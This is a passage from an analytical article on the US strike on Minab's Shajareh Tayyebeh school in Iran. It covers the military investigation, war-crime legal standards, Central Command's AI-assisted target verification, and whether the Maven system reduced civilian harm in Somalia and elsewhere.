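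A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. Cooper had ordered an investigation by a general from outside Central Command, and the official said this was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed an independent inquiry. Central Command then needed more time with the report because the failures went back years. One of Cohen's sources replied that both reviews could have taken place at the same time.

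Either explanation leaves a safety problem. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, although the lessons could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Aviation investigators avoid this problem by issuing urgent safety recommendations before they determine the cause. Central Command could have told every targeting cell to hold off striking any fixed target without a recent image, while keeping the names and the question of blame confidential. Whether it did so is not public.

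Investigators also need protection from the people whose decisions they examine. One source told Cohen that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing DIA assessment after one in 2025 contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director later lost his job. The source was anonymous and describing other people's motives, so the claim deserves caution. But a headquarters that controls the evidence about its own strike will attract such suspicions even if it acts properly.

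### The legal findings

EconoTimes reported that the UN mission found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. A fact-finding mission can't convict anyone, and it uses a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial.

A state can break the duty to take feasible precautions through carelessness alone. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch both concluded in March that the United States had broken this duty. A war crime, however, generally also requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or, on some views, recklessness. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of that state of mind, and that the failure in Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to argue otherwise.

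*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) is the first part of an analysis of whether the available evidence shows a violation of international humanitarian law. Just Security published it on 17 November. For such an analysis, the bypassed warnings matter more than the old image, because an officer who saw a warning and dismissed it knew there was a risk, while one who never learned that the data were old may have been careless. A log of overrides would show which happened, and it could clear an officer as well as incriminate one.

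### Central Command's reforms

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April. Manson, who saw the unpublished document, reports that it tells staff to share standardised intelligence rather than rely on local databases. This addresses the problem of the lost note, provided that engineers connect the databases.

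The AI check's independence depends on what it examines. A model that reads the same database record will repeat the record's mistake, while one that examines a new satellite picture has separate evidence about the building. A comparison with public maps, which The Decoder says some targeting experts favour, would be more independent still because the information comes from outside the military.

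Suppose that 20 of 1,000 supposed military sites have become schools, clinics or homes. An AI check catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. With a recent picture of every site, it flags 18 of the 20 along with 49 real military sites. Staff would have to examine only 67 sites in detail, but would miss the other two changed sites. If only half of the changed sites have recent pictures, the check catches nine and misses 11. A better model could catch at most one more, while recent pictures of the other ten changed sites would let the same check catch about nine more.

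For a site without a recent picture, the display should read "no recent image", because a green "verified" label would make staff less likely to look for themselves. An enemy could also list a barracks as a school on a public map. A mismatch with the map should send the case to a person rather than automatically approve or cancel the strike.

Central Command could test the new check on sites whose history is known, such as old bases that have become housing estates. It could give the system the old records and count how many of the known changes it finds. If the check would not have flagged the Minab school with the data available on 27 February, it doesn't fix the fault that prompted it.

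### Whether Maven has reduced civilian harm

A single strike can't show whether Maven increases or reduces civilian deaths overall. Supporters expect better data to make strikes more accurate, and the Pentagon promised "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" in its 2023 data and AI strategy. But it has published no comparison of civilian harm with and without Maven to support the word "precise".

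*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The headline makes the stronger claim that harm increased with the introduction of AI. Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017, after engineers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so outsiders can't directly compare them with strikes that did not.

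Other changes could explain an increase. In March 2017 Trump approved looser rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and commanders carried out the first strike under them that June. Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Comparing the years before and after Maven's arrival would therefore also compare stricter rules with looser ones. Reporting changed too, as the command first acknowledged civilian deaths from its strikes in Somalia in April 2019.

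A fairer test would compare strikes from June until November 2017, which came under the new rules but before Maven, with strikes in 2018. The numbers would be small, though. If civilians died in three of 30 strikes before Maven and six of 47 afterwards, the rate would rise from 10% to about 13%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Such small numbers could also hide a real improvement, so a finding of "no evidence" does not show that Maven had no effect.

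Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to survivors, the people inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody had established that it was a threat.

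Official evidence from Iran is limited too. Cooper told Congress that only one of the 39 incidents listed in a New York Times article, Minab, matched a US strike. He said he and his staff had looked into them over a weekend. A quick check of one newspaper's list can't provide a rate of civilian harm for 13,000 targets.

Claims that strikes have become more precise and that they now do more harm could both be true. Suppose that 10% of strikes harmed civilians before a new system arrived and 7% did afterwards. If the number of strikes rose from 35 to 63 a year, the number that harmed civilians would still rise from about 3.5 to 4.4.
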